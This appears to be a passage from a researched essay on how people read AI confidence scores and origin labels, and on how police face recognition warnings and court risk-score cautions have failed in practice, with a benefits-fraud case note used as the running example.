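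The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence scores were accurate, 7.2 points when they were too high, and 6.5 points when they were too low. When the scores were too high, the rate at which people followed the AI's wrong advice rose from 28% to 41%. Only 26% of the people shown those scores noticed the problem, and most thought the scores were about right.

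A second experiment, also with 126 people, tested a remedy. The researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on each practice answer. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. But they also came to distrust its predictions and started rejecting good advice, although the predictions were as accurate as before. Their final accuracy did not improve significantly. An agency that attaches the warning "this program overstates its confidence" to a note could get the same result. Correcting the confidence figure before anyone sees it, for example by temperature scaling, avoids the problem.

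People can learn to make the correction themselves if they get enough feedback. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of a task in which an AI stated which colour of moving dots was more common and how confident it was. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

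| The AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 rounds | Accuracy in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate in direction, no bias | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model the learning with a formula close to temperature scaling:

log odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log odds of stated confidence

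Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Temperature scaling is the special case in which b is 0 and w is 1/T. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69, although people varied widely. Someone with those values would read a stated confidence of 50% as about 65%, and 20% as about 41%. After each round, the model compares the perceived accuracy with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts both b and w in proportion to the error.

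Under the formula, people learn by adjusting to their errors, so a caseworker who never sees an outcome might never learn. For motive, an agency usually has only other officials' opinions. The experiment also made learning easier because the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have scored 97%. Even so, 44% of participants in the reversed condition still had not learned the pattern in the last 20 rounds.

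Accurate confidence does not always produce the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it was. This makes sense if people tend to underuse good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. With its help, participants were right 49.8% of the time, well below what they could have expected from copying its answers. An explanation of the AI's answer made them more confident but no more accurate.

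A designer could therefore argue for inflating the figures. That would be hard to defend in a benefits office, because the claimant has to respond to the same figure that the caseworker reads. Inflating 60% to 75% would also push some claimants over the threshold for a penalty.

### How far readings of "likely" spread

Many institutions state probability in words, and people read the words differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered this after a 1951 report described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. In a later test, 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports assigned percentages to a set of such phrases. They broadly agreed on "better than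 even" but differed widely on most of the others.

A published scale only partly solves the problem. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%. In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public in 24 countries reads these terms. Readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their readings closer to the official meaning and helped them tell the terms apart. The pattern was similar across 17 languages.

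Official scales also contradict one another. The claimant's 60% is "likely" on the ODNI's scale but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. In 2015, Budescu and other colleagues built scales for climate science and intelligence analysis from how people use the words. Readers understood these better than the institutions' own scales.

Small differences in a language model's phrasing may have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that opened with a given phrase:

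| Opening words | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All of the paper's figures are multiples of four, so each probably comes from 25 responses. With so few responses, the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the overall range is too wide for that. A program that turned the same 60% into "I'm not sure" in one file and "I'm fairly sure" in another would lead officials to treat the two claimants very differently.

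These results support giving a number with a word beside it, as in "probably (60%)". Readers understand the probability better in this format, but understanding comes before any of the three outcomes, and the results don't show that it leads to better decisions.

### Labels that name a machine as the author

Readers have to do more with an origin label than with a confidence label, because they must work out what machine authorship implies. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 test of origin labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an argument about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the arguments, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told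 others that it was a human policy expert, and showed the rest no label.

The arguments moved people's support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. People with the AI label moved 0.11 points more than people without a label and 1.04 points less than people with the human label, but neither difference was statistically significant. The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Most participants believed the label they saw, including 94.6% of those with the AI label. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published version's figure as 92% for both labels together.

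The experiment does not rule out a small effect. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have reduced the shift by up to 1.7 points, less than a fifth of it. Among participants who believed their label, the shift differed by 1.8 points between the AI and human labels, which was close to statistical significance. Older participants reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

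Ignoring the label may have been reasonable, because the messages gave reasons, and a reader can weigh a reason without knowing who wrote it. The case note "Claimant deliberately withheld income" gives no reasons, so its weight depends entirely on its source. An official should therefore pay more attention to its origin label than these readers paid to theirs, but the experiment can't show whether officials do. The experiment's label also called the AI an expert, which may have reduced the doubt that a plain "AI-generated" label would raise.

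Other experiments did find that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labelled as coming from AI instead of a human. In another, people who learned that AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent, but were just as willing to use or share the advice.

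Lawyers may be more sceptical. In a 2024 experiment by Jakub Harašta, Tereza Novotná and Jaromír Šavelka, 75 lawyers and law students rated legal documents and preferred those they believed a human had written. Discounting every machine judgement equally could be as unhelpful as ignoring the label, because officials would trust the program's reliable comparison of two income figures no more than its guess about motive.

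### What people remember a week later

Even an official who takes a label seriously may forget it before the case comes up again. According to the source monitoring framework, a theory from cognitive psychology, people usually infer a memory's source from its features, such as where they were, what the page looked like and how much mental effort they remember, rather than storing the source with the memory. When two sources produce similar material, those features help less, and people fall back on cues such as how familiar or easy the idea feels.

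Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested how well people remember which parts of their work came from AI. They asked 184 people to come up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, using a chatbot for half of the ideas. The participants then wrote a sentence about each idea, using the chatbot for half of the sentences. About a week later, in a test few of them expected, they saw the sentences again and had to remember where the ideas and the wording came from.

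| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% | 80% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% | 89% |

Guessing would give 50% correct answers. When people had written their own sentence about the chatbot's idea, they usually remembered the idea as theirs. Their confidence in those answers averaged 80 out of 100 and was about the same whether they were right or wrong, so they could not have known which memories to check.

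This is the most worrying result for a caseworker who rewrites a program's conclusion. Suppose Helen Price reads "deliberate, 60%" and writes a paragraph in her own words about why the omission looks suspicious. If a tribunal asks her a month later whether she reached that view herself, she may sincerely say yes. The participants worked on trivial problems and had no reason to keep track, and an official who expects to testify might take more care. But a record made at the time is better evidence of who judged the claimant than Price's memory is.

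People who only read a judgement may remember even less. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites. Three sites offered AI-written content, like ChatGPT, and three offered human-written content, like Wikipedia. After a short unrelated task, participants saw the statements again, mixed with 42 new ones, and had to name the site each came from.

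The researchers used mistakes about where a statement came from to find out what people remembered. Someone who has forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT, but remembers that a machine wrote it, should guess another AI site more often than Wikipedia. A statistical model separated this kind of memory from lucky guesses. When people recognised a statement but could not trace it to a particular site, the estimated probability that they remembered whether a machine or a human wrote it was 0.00 for AI-written statements and 0.12 for human-written ones. The estimated probability that they recognised a statement at all was 0.79.

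Participants also had almost no memory of the individual websites, so they may never have looked at the sources. Nobody had asked them to, and the pages had no explicit label. Metzger and colleagues plan to make the sources more prominent in a follow-up. The result suggests that officials who skim a file will remember the claims about the claimant but forget that a program made them, which is another reason to state the origin in the same sentence as the claim.

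### Telling people to disregard something

Readers may keep relying on a judgement after its author withdraws it, a related problem that psychologists call the continued influence effect. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one stated that the cupboard had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the messages offered another cause, such as arson.

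In a 2010 study by Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and David Tang, warning people about the effect in detail before they read the story reduced it but did not remove it. Experience in weighing evidence doesn't fully protect people either. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave American judges hypothetical cases containing information that the law told them to ignore. The information still affected the judges' decisions in several cases, such as one with a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client, but they managed to disregard it in others, including one with an unlawfully obtained confession.

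The lesson for the benefits agency is to explain the discrepancy when it withdraws a finding, if it can. Writing only "The finding of deliberate concealment is withdrawn" leaves the reader with two conflicting income figures and no explanation. "The employer reported an April bonus in March" gives the £300 an innocent cause. But the agency often won't know the true cause, because findings about motive are commonly withdrawn for lack of evidence.

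### From volunteers to caseworkers

Most participants in these experiments were lay people working online for small payments on tasks with known answers, and a mistake cost them a few cents. A benefits official knows the rules and has colleagues to ask, but also has a queue of files and perhaps a manager who counts closed cases. In several experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the program's, which officials don't have to do when handling an ordinary case file.

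Some experiments with professionals have found that showing them probabilities helps. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Philipp Tschandl and colleagues, in which most participants were dermatologists or trainees. Participants' accuracy rose from 64% to 77% when they saw the AI's probability for each possible diagnosis. But when the researchers made the AI give wrong answers, it misled even the experts.

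Radiologists in an experiment by the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues benefited less. They received an AI's probabilities for findings on chest X-rays, and their diagnoses did not improve on average. The researchers found that radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view, and mistakenly treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray. The second mistake is the double counting described earlier. Radiologists made it even though they could see the probability and knew a machine had produced it, which is a reason to label the program's sources as well as its confidence and origin.

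Few of the experiments test judgements about what somebody intended. The income task used by Zhang and colleagues concerns a person, but the answer can be checked against a census record. They also discuss an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan on detecting deception, in which people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. Showing people the AI's prediction, its accuracy or an explanation made them more willing to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Their overall accuracy rose because the AI was so much more accurate than they were.

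The experiment closest to the case note is a 2024 study by Alicia von Schenk and colleagues, in which people decided whether to accuse a stranger of lying in a short written statement. Without an algorithm, participants were reluctant to accuse anyone. When they could ask for a lie-detection algorithm's prediction, only a minority did, but those who asked usually made the accusation if the algorithm predicted a lie. The algorithm was better than people at spotting lies but still made many mistakes. Participants were therefore making accusations they would otherwise have hesitated to make, based on predictions they knew came from a program.

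Officials might be more careful than the participants in that experiment, who would not meet the person they accused or have to defend the accusation at a hearing. Officials might also be less careful, since an agency that buys a fraud program has already signalled that it wants accusations. A test with caseworkers could settle some of this. An agency could take the 200 investigated mismatches from its answer key, remove the outcomes, and give the files to other caseworkers with and without labels. It should count wrongful penalties separately from missed fraud, because a label that only makes everyone hesitate will reduce the first and increase the second. A few weeks later, it should also ask the caseworkers which of the judgements were their own.

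## What police and courts have done with warning labels

American police have worked for years with a similar label on face recognition results, where a mistake can put someone in jail for months. Officers who have a picture of an unknown suspect can use a face recognition program to search a database for similar faces, and the result usually comes with a written warning about how far to trust it. The program infers identity rather than intent, but the warning, like the label on the benefits note, is meant to stop the next reader from treating a machine's guess as an established fact. Errors are also easier to discover here, because an alibi can disprove a match, while hardly anything can disprove a finding of intent.

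### The standard warning

The warning in *Facial Recognition* (2026), the New York City Police Department's current policy, has typical wording. A possible match "shall be treated as an investigative lead only" and "does not by itself establish probable cause", the level of suspicion that American police need for an arrest or a warrant. The software returns a pool of candidates, and a trained investigator compares each face with the suspect's picture. Colleagues review any likely match and a supervisor approves it. The detective then gets a report that includes the warning, and must find corroborating evidence before arresting anyone.

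On paper, this is a condition of use. The earlier reviews add less than they seem to, because the reviewers mostly look at the same two pictures.

Other police bodies use similar wording, as does a policy on the Kentucky League of Cities website (2025). *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (Wessler, 2024) quotes the International Association of Chiefs of Police calling a match "a strong clue, and nothing more". Detroit's 2019 policy put the warning in capital letters. More than three years later, Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking.

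A warning can also leave out what officers should do next. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a Florida man named Robert Dillon, describes the policy in Jacksonville Beach. The policy calls matches "strictly investigative leads" but does not specify what other evidence officers need or what they must tell the judge who signs the warrant.

### What officers did after a match

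In January 2025, *The Washington Post* published an investigation by Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer into how police follow up matches. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* gives the main figures:

| Departments | Number |
|---|---|
| The reporters found that they use face recognition | 75 |
| Shared records of cases that led to arrests | 40 |
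| Gave too little detail to show whether officers sought other evidence | 17 |
| Gave enough detail | 23 |
| Of those 23, had arrested people without independent evidence | 15 |

The 15 departments were in 12 states. Most were breaking their own rules, according to the reporters' summary in Online Journalism Awards' *Arrested by AI*. Officers often "confirmed" a match only by comparing the faces themselves or by showing a witness a photo line-up.

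The figures count departments, not arrests, so a department that skipped the check once counts the same as one that never checked. They do show that departments often did not treat the warning as a condition of use. In the eight wrongful arrests known at the time, police had not checked alibis in six and had not collected key evidence in five, according to Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025).

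In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after a false match. By July, the ACLU had added a fifteenth, Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, had held for nearly three months over a car theft. Two newer cases bring the total to at least 17. In September, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported that Jacksonville deputies had arrested a supermarket manager at work and falsely accused him of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online. In November, Reuters reported that police in Kentucky had jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio over a cheque fraud, although he was not at the bank when the culprit presented the cheque.

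The longest detentions often involved several agencies. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, cites a March 2026 *New York Times* report on the case. The software's maker said independent corroboration was required. Fargo police, who had obtained the warrant, admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools. Lipps has since sued the city and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

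Some officers have admitted breaking the rule. In a lawsuit over the 2023 arrest of Jason Killinger in Reno, Nevada, the arresting officer testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there was none, according to the complaint, as reported in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The testimony does not show whether the officer knew this at the time.

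### How the warning gets lost

Yu and Wessler describe how an inference about Kimberlee Williams became evidence over two messages. Someone had impersonated customers at banks in three Maryland counties and withdrawn thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through a face recognition program and replied with Williams's name.

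The bank investigator told police in the first county that the identification came from facial recognition software, but not who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties learned only that the suspect was "recognized" as Williams, "a suspect in" the first county's investigation. They could not have heeded a warning about facial recognition, because the message they received didn't mention the technology. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

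The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) describes an Ohio case in which the detective received the warning. It was written in support of the defendant, Qeyeon Tolbert. A regional intelligence office sent the detective's team search results from the face recognition company Clearview AI. The results contained at least eight candidate photographs, and every page carried a notice that they were only leads. The office's email called Tolbert a "likely match". In the search warrant application, the detective wrote that police had "received an identification" and did not mention face recognition.

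The trial court threw out the evidence from the search, and the state appealed, arguing that the sentence made no difference to the grounds for the search. The ACLU replied in its brief that nothing else in the application linked the suspect to Tolbert's apartment, rather than just to the building.

The brief relies on *State v. Castagnola*, a 2015 Ohio Supreme Court ruling that comes close to attributable inference. The court held that an officer who presents an inference as a fact, which it called a "hidden inference", takes over the judge's job of deciding what the facts show. A court must ask how much the inference mattered to the judge's decision and how complex the reasoning behind it was. If the inference was significant and the officer hid it deliberately or with conscious indifference, the warrant is invalid. If the officer was merely careless, the court deletes the inference, restores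 the omitted facts and considers whether those facts would have justified the warrant. That last step resembles Doyle's truth maintenance system, but a court does it by hand, after the search.

In 2024, a Minnesota judge similarly separated evidence that depended on a software match from evidence that did not. An analyst had run a burglary suspect's picture through a program, looked through 20 booking photographs and picked out Gerald Archambault, but had not kept the list of results. The judge excluded the match because the method did not reliably produce accurate results, but the case could continue because someone had separately given police Archambault's name.

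The ruling in Osorio's lawsuit may make officers personally liable for not disclosing how they identified a suspect when they seek a warrant. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the federal judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also found "good reason" to think no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the case to continue. But unlike the Michigan officials, he has not been granted immunity at this stage.

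### Why a line-up is weak corroboration

An officer who follows the warning and looks for more evidence may still make the case look stronger than it is. Dillon's complaint describes how this can happen. Its claims are allegations, though it quotes the police file at length.

In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage on a computer screen. A sergeant in another agency searched for the face and reported that it was "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. Police then showed the restaurant's manager Dillon's photograph among five others. The manager, who knew the culprit as a regular customer, chose Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure.

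The warrant application presented Dillon as identified by both the manager and the software. It left out his denial, the distance to his home and a search of licence plate cameras that had found neither of his vehicles in the county. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The 93% was a similarity score, the program's measure of how closely two faces resemble each other, not the probability that they belong to the same person. A Florida database that Jacksonville's sheriff's office can search held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one in ten million images of innocent people scores at least 93% against a given suspect. A search would then return about four innocent lookalikes. If the culprit's picture is also in the database and scores at least 93%, each candidate has roughly a one in five chance of being the culprit. If the culprit is not in the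 database, every candidate is innocent, whatever the scores.

Police then place the candidate's photograph in a line-up with others, known as fillers, that they choose to resemble the candidate. But the software selected the candidate for resembling the culprit, so an innocent candidate will usually look more like the culprit than any of the fillers do. A witness who expects to see the culprit is likely to pick the innocent candidate.

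Suppose, using invented figures, that witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time, an innocent lookalike found by face recognition 40% of the time, and an innocent suspect found in some other way 5% of the time. An identification then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 after a face recognition search, compared with 12 in an ordinary case. If the suspect had a one in five chance of being guilty before the line-up, the witness's choice should raise that to 27%. An officer who treats the line-up as an ordinary one will put it at 75%.

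According to the ACLU complaint, the witness's choice "merely repeats" the match. That is slightly too strong, because the witness adds a memory of the culprit that the software never had, whereas the stopped benefit payment added nothing to the flag. But the memory is of a face, and the software has already compared faces. A phone record or a bank transaction could distinguish between two people who look alike.

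Yu and Wessler describe 14 wrongful arrests and attribute at least seven of them to line-ups of this kind. In others, including Williams's, the only confirmation was an officer's comparison of the photographs. Detroit's police chief has acknowledged that going straight from a match to a line-up can taint the result, and the city has since restricted the practice. If police took the fillers from the software's list of candidates, the suspect would not stand out, but one of the fillers might be the culprit.

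### The police reply, and the missing rate

Defenders of the technology blame the officers who ignored the warnings. Biometric Update argues that the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who look like the suspect, and that police are responsible for the arrests. This is fair in cases such as Lipps's, where a basic check of her whereabouts would have cleared her. But the warnings depend on busy officers following them, so they have to be judged partly by how often officers do.

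The NYPD states that it has never arrested anyone solely because of a face recognition result. But it arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025, although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. The ACLU complaint lists his case among those in which police followed a match with a line-up or another visual comparison. Such an arrest technically complies with a rule against arresting someone solely because of a match, without serving the rule's purpose.

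Matches also help to solve crimes and sometimes to clear people. The NYPD reported receiving 9,850 search requests in 2019 and finding 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murder cases. In Florida, prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn with vehicular homicide after a crash in which he said he had been the passenger. They dropped the charge after his lawyers used Clearview AI to find a passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger seat, as *The New York Times* reported in 2022.

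Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases. Seventeen wrongful arrests would be very few among hundreds of thousands of searches, but the true number could be much higher. The *Post* obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and found that authorities routinely did not tell defendants about the software, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. An innocent person who accepts a plea bargain without knowing about a match will not be counted. The cases also leave out correct matches, and bad matches that officers dropped because they took the warning seriously. The NYPD's figure of 2,510 possible matches doesn't show how many were right.

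Laboratory tests don't show how accurate facial recognition software is when police use it. Katie Kinsey of New York University's Policing Project told the *Post* that the software is nearly perfect with clear photographs, but that nobody has independently tested it as police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list.

### Written cautions for judges

Courts have tried a longer warning for software that predicts crime. In 2013, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose calculation was secret.

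In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ordered that reports containing COMPAS scores must caution judges that:

1. the company treats its method as a trade secret, so nobody can see how the program weighs each factor;
2. the scores come from data about groups and cannot identify a particular person as high-risk;
3. the program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
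4. some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately classes minority offenders as high-risk;
5. its makers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The ruling therefore partly sets a condition on using the score. However, a judge can nearly always find other reasons, such as the defendant's criminal record, and some of them are also inputs to the score.

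None of the cautions includes an error rate for the scores. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid estimated in 2018, using data from Florida, that COMPAS correctly predicted whether people would reoffend within two years about 65% of the time. Online volunteers who read a short description of each defendant were about as accurate.

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), an experiment by Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača, tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates. But participants became no better at identifying who would reoffend, and their bail decisions did not change. Plainer wording and information about the program's low accuracy made little difference.

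This is to be expected from a warning that is the same in every case. It can make readers more doubtful in general, but it can't help them tell a good score from a bad one. The notice on a face recognition result has the same weakness, since it is identical for a sharp passport-style photograph and a blurred picture of a screen. A useful warning in Dillon's case would have described the poor image and listed the other candidates.

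The participants were not judges, and the best studies of judges examine the scores without testing the cautions:

- **Virginia sentencing.** Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges used the scores less over time, and were often lenient with young defendants, whom the program rated as high-risk.
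- **Kentucky bail.** Stevenson found that a 2011 law making risk assessment mandatory changed judges' decisions at first, but they gradually returned to their old habits.
- **Wisconsin bail.** In a randomised trial in Dane County, Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave a judge the scores in some cases and not in others. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.
- **Hypothetical sentencing.** Jennifer Skeem and colleagues gave 340 judges an invented case. The same risk information made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a richer one.

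Judges therefore don't simply obey the scores, which weakens the most common fear about using them. But a judge may reject a score for a sound reason, such as a defendant's youth, or a bad one, such as an assumption about poverty. Wisconsin's cautions do not require judges to record how much weight they gave the score, so a later reader may be unable to tell which kind of reason it was.

### Human review at Homeland Security

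Human review is a safeguard in police policies, but the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs border control and immigration enforcement, has cited it as a reason other safeguards do not apply. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), an opinion article by an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, describes the dispute.

A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, including assessing the effects on people's rights, training staff and letting those affected appeal. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. DHS has declined to classify several tools as high-impact, although they are presumptively so under the memorandum. According to Froude, DHS reasons that staff do not rely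 fully on the output when they decide what to do.

One example is a surveillance tower that detects people near the border and alerts agents. DHS says that the system "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. More generally, Froude argues that people can't review an output independently once they have seen it.

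The general argument is too broad. Any information influences the person who reads it, so the argument would cover every tool that informs an official, which the memorandum clearly does not intend. DHS also makes a reasonable point about the tower, since an agent can look at the image and see that the "person" is a deer. But "not fully relied upon" is a much weaker test than "not a principal basis". A detective who has a face match and a line-up built around it would pass the weaker test, because the detective has not relied fully on the match.

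DHS could support its position with records of how often staff reject an output, and what other evidence they had when they accepted one. Such records matter more for ELITE, an app that immigration agents use to map people they might deport, which Froude also discusses. In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that ELITE gives a confidence score for each person's address. To check that score, someone would have to compare past scores with where people turned out to live, which an agent can't do from the screen. The memorandum requires testing before use only for systems that an agency classes as high-impact.

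## Making the labels a condition of use, and the objections

Orlando's police department has a warning much like New York's. Its policy, quoted by the conservative campaign group Right on Crime, treats a face recognition result as only an investigative lead. Orlando officers nevertheless used the software and a decades-old mugshot to connect Beau Burgess with a fraud at a hotel, and a hotel employee then picked him from a line-up. Officers in another county arrested him. Burgess had a timecard showing that he was at work 70 miles away, and prosecutors dropped the case.

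A condition of use blocks the next step, which Orlando's notice left to whoever read it. Two Florida bills in 2026 would have barred police from holding a line-up after a face recognition match unless they had a separate reason to suspect the person, but neither bill got a hearing.

The payment system could block the "stop payment" command until the benefits note had an author, a record of origin, a tested confidence and some independent support. Similarly, the US Labor Department insisted that Michigan investigate fully before making any finding of fraud.

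"Independent" needs a definition, or officials will count the same evidence twice. Maryland law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" besides a face recognition match. The ACLU of Maryland urged the state police to specify that a line-up alone can't meet this requirement. Similarly, a second program that reads the same payroll return shouldn't count as support for the benefits note, but a bank statement or the claimant's own answer could.

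### How probable is probable enough

Suppose the agency is deciding whether to penalise a claimant. Let p be the probability that the claimant acted deliberately, L1 the loss from penalising an honest person and L2 the loss from missing a dishonest one. Penalising has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L1, and not penalising has an expected loss of p × L2. The penalty is the better choice only if:

p > L1/(L1 + L2)

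The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains how legal theorists use this reasoning to interpret standards of proof. The threshold is 90% if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case. The claimant's 60% would justify a penalty only if penalising an honest person were less than one and a half times as bad as missing a dishonest one.

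Each action has its own threshold, because a mistaken phone call does much less harm than a mistaken penalty. With invented losses:

| Action | Loss if the claimant was honest (L1) | Loss from not acting if the claimant was dishonest (L2) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the claimant | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Hold back the disputed £300 for two weeks | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Impose a fraud penalty | 9 | 1 | 90% |

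A note at 60% confidence would allow the first two actions but not the penalty. The losses shouldn't be chosen by the program's supplier or by an agency that keeps the penalties it collects, since both would have a reason to set L1 too low.

The rule also depends on an accurate p. The two expected losses are equal at 90%, so suppose the agency penalises at 90% or above. If 100 notes are each labelled 90% and that figure is accurate, penalising everyone harms 10 honest claimants, for a loss of 90, and dropping every case misses 90 dishonest ones, also a loss of 90. But if only 70 of the notes are right, penalising everyone produces a loss of 30 × 9 = 270, while dropping every case produces a loss of 70. The notes still meet the threshold, but acting on them does nearly four times as much harm as ignoring them.

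The condition therefore has to require a confidence figure that somebody has checked for calibration. An agency may never have enough reliable outcomes to support a figure of 90% for a judgement about motive. In that case, it could not use the program's note as grounds for the penalty.

### Whether any probability is enough

Some philosophers think even an accurate probability above the threshold can be insufficient. L. Jonathan Cohen published a puzzle in 1977 in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. There are no paper tickets, and no witness can say who paid. If the organisers sue a random spectator, the probability that this person did not pay is 50.1%, above the usual civil standard. The organisers could therefore win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

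Most people think the organisers should lose. Ross (2021) notes in *Justice in epistemic gaps* that psychologists have found a similar reluctance to rely on bare statistics, which they call the Wells effect. The puzzle is called the proof paradox because the evidence seems to meet the standard of proof but doesn't seem to justify a verdict.

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests that people feel such cases lack evidence with the right causal connection to the fact in dispute. In Thomson's example, a weaving taxi causes a crash at night. The injured driver couldn't see its colour, but six in ten taxis in town belong to Red Cab. The probability that Red Cab was responsible is 60%, the same figure as on the benefits note. If a witness reported that the taxi looked red, the taxi's colour would explain the report. Red Cab's share of the town's taxis has no such connection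 to this accident.

The benefits file falls in between. Concealing income would explain why the two figures differ, so the mismatch is connected to what this claimant did, but an honest mistake would explain it too. The program rates "deliberately" as more likely only because 60% of earlier claimants with a similar gap acted deliberately, so its evidence about motive is much like the share of red taxis. An email in which the claimant described hiding the money would be more like the witness's testimony.

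Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, doubts that anyone can draw this line clearly. If one gatecrasher had paid, 500 people would have paid instead of 499, so even the rodeo's statistics depend on what each spectator did. A judge who refuses bail because of someone's demeanour, job history and criminal record also relies on generalisations from what other people have done, which usually nobody has tested.

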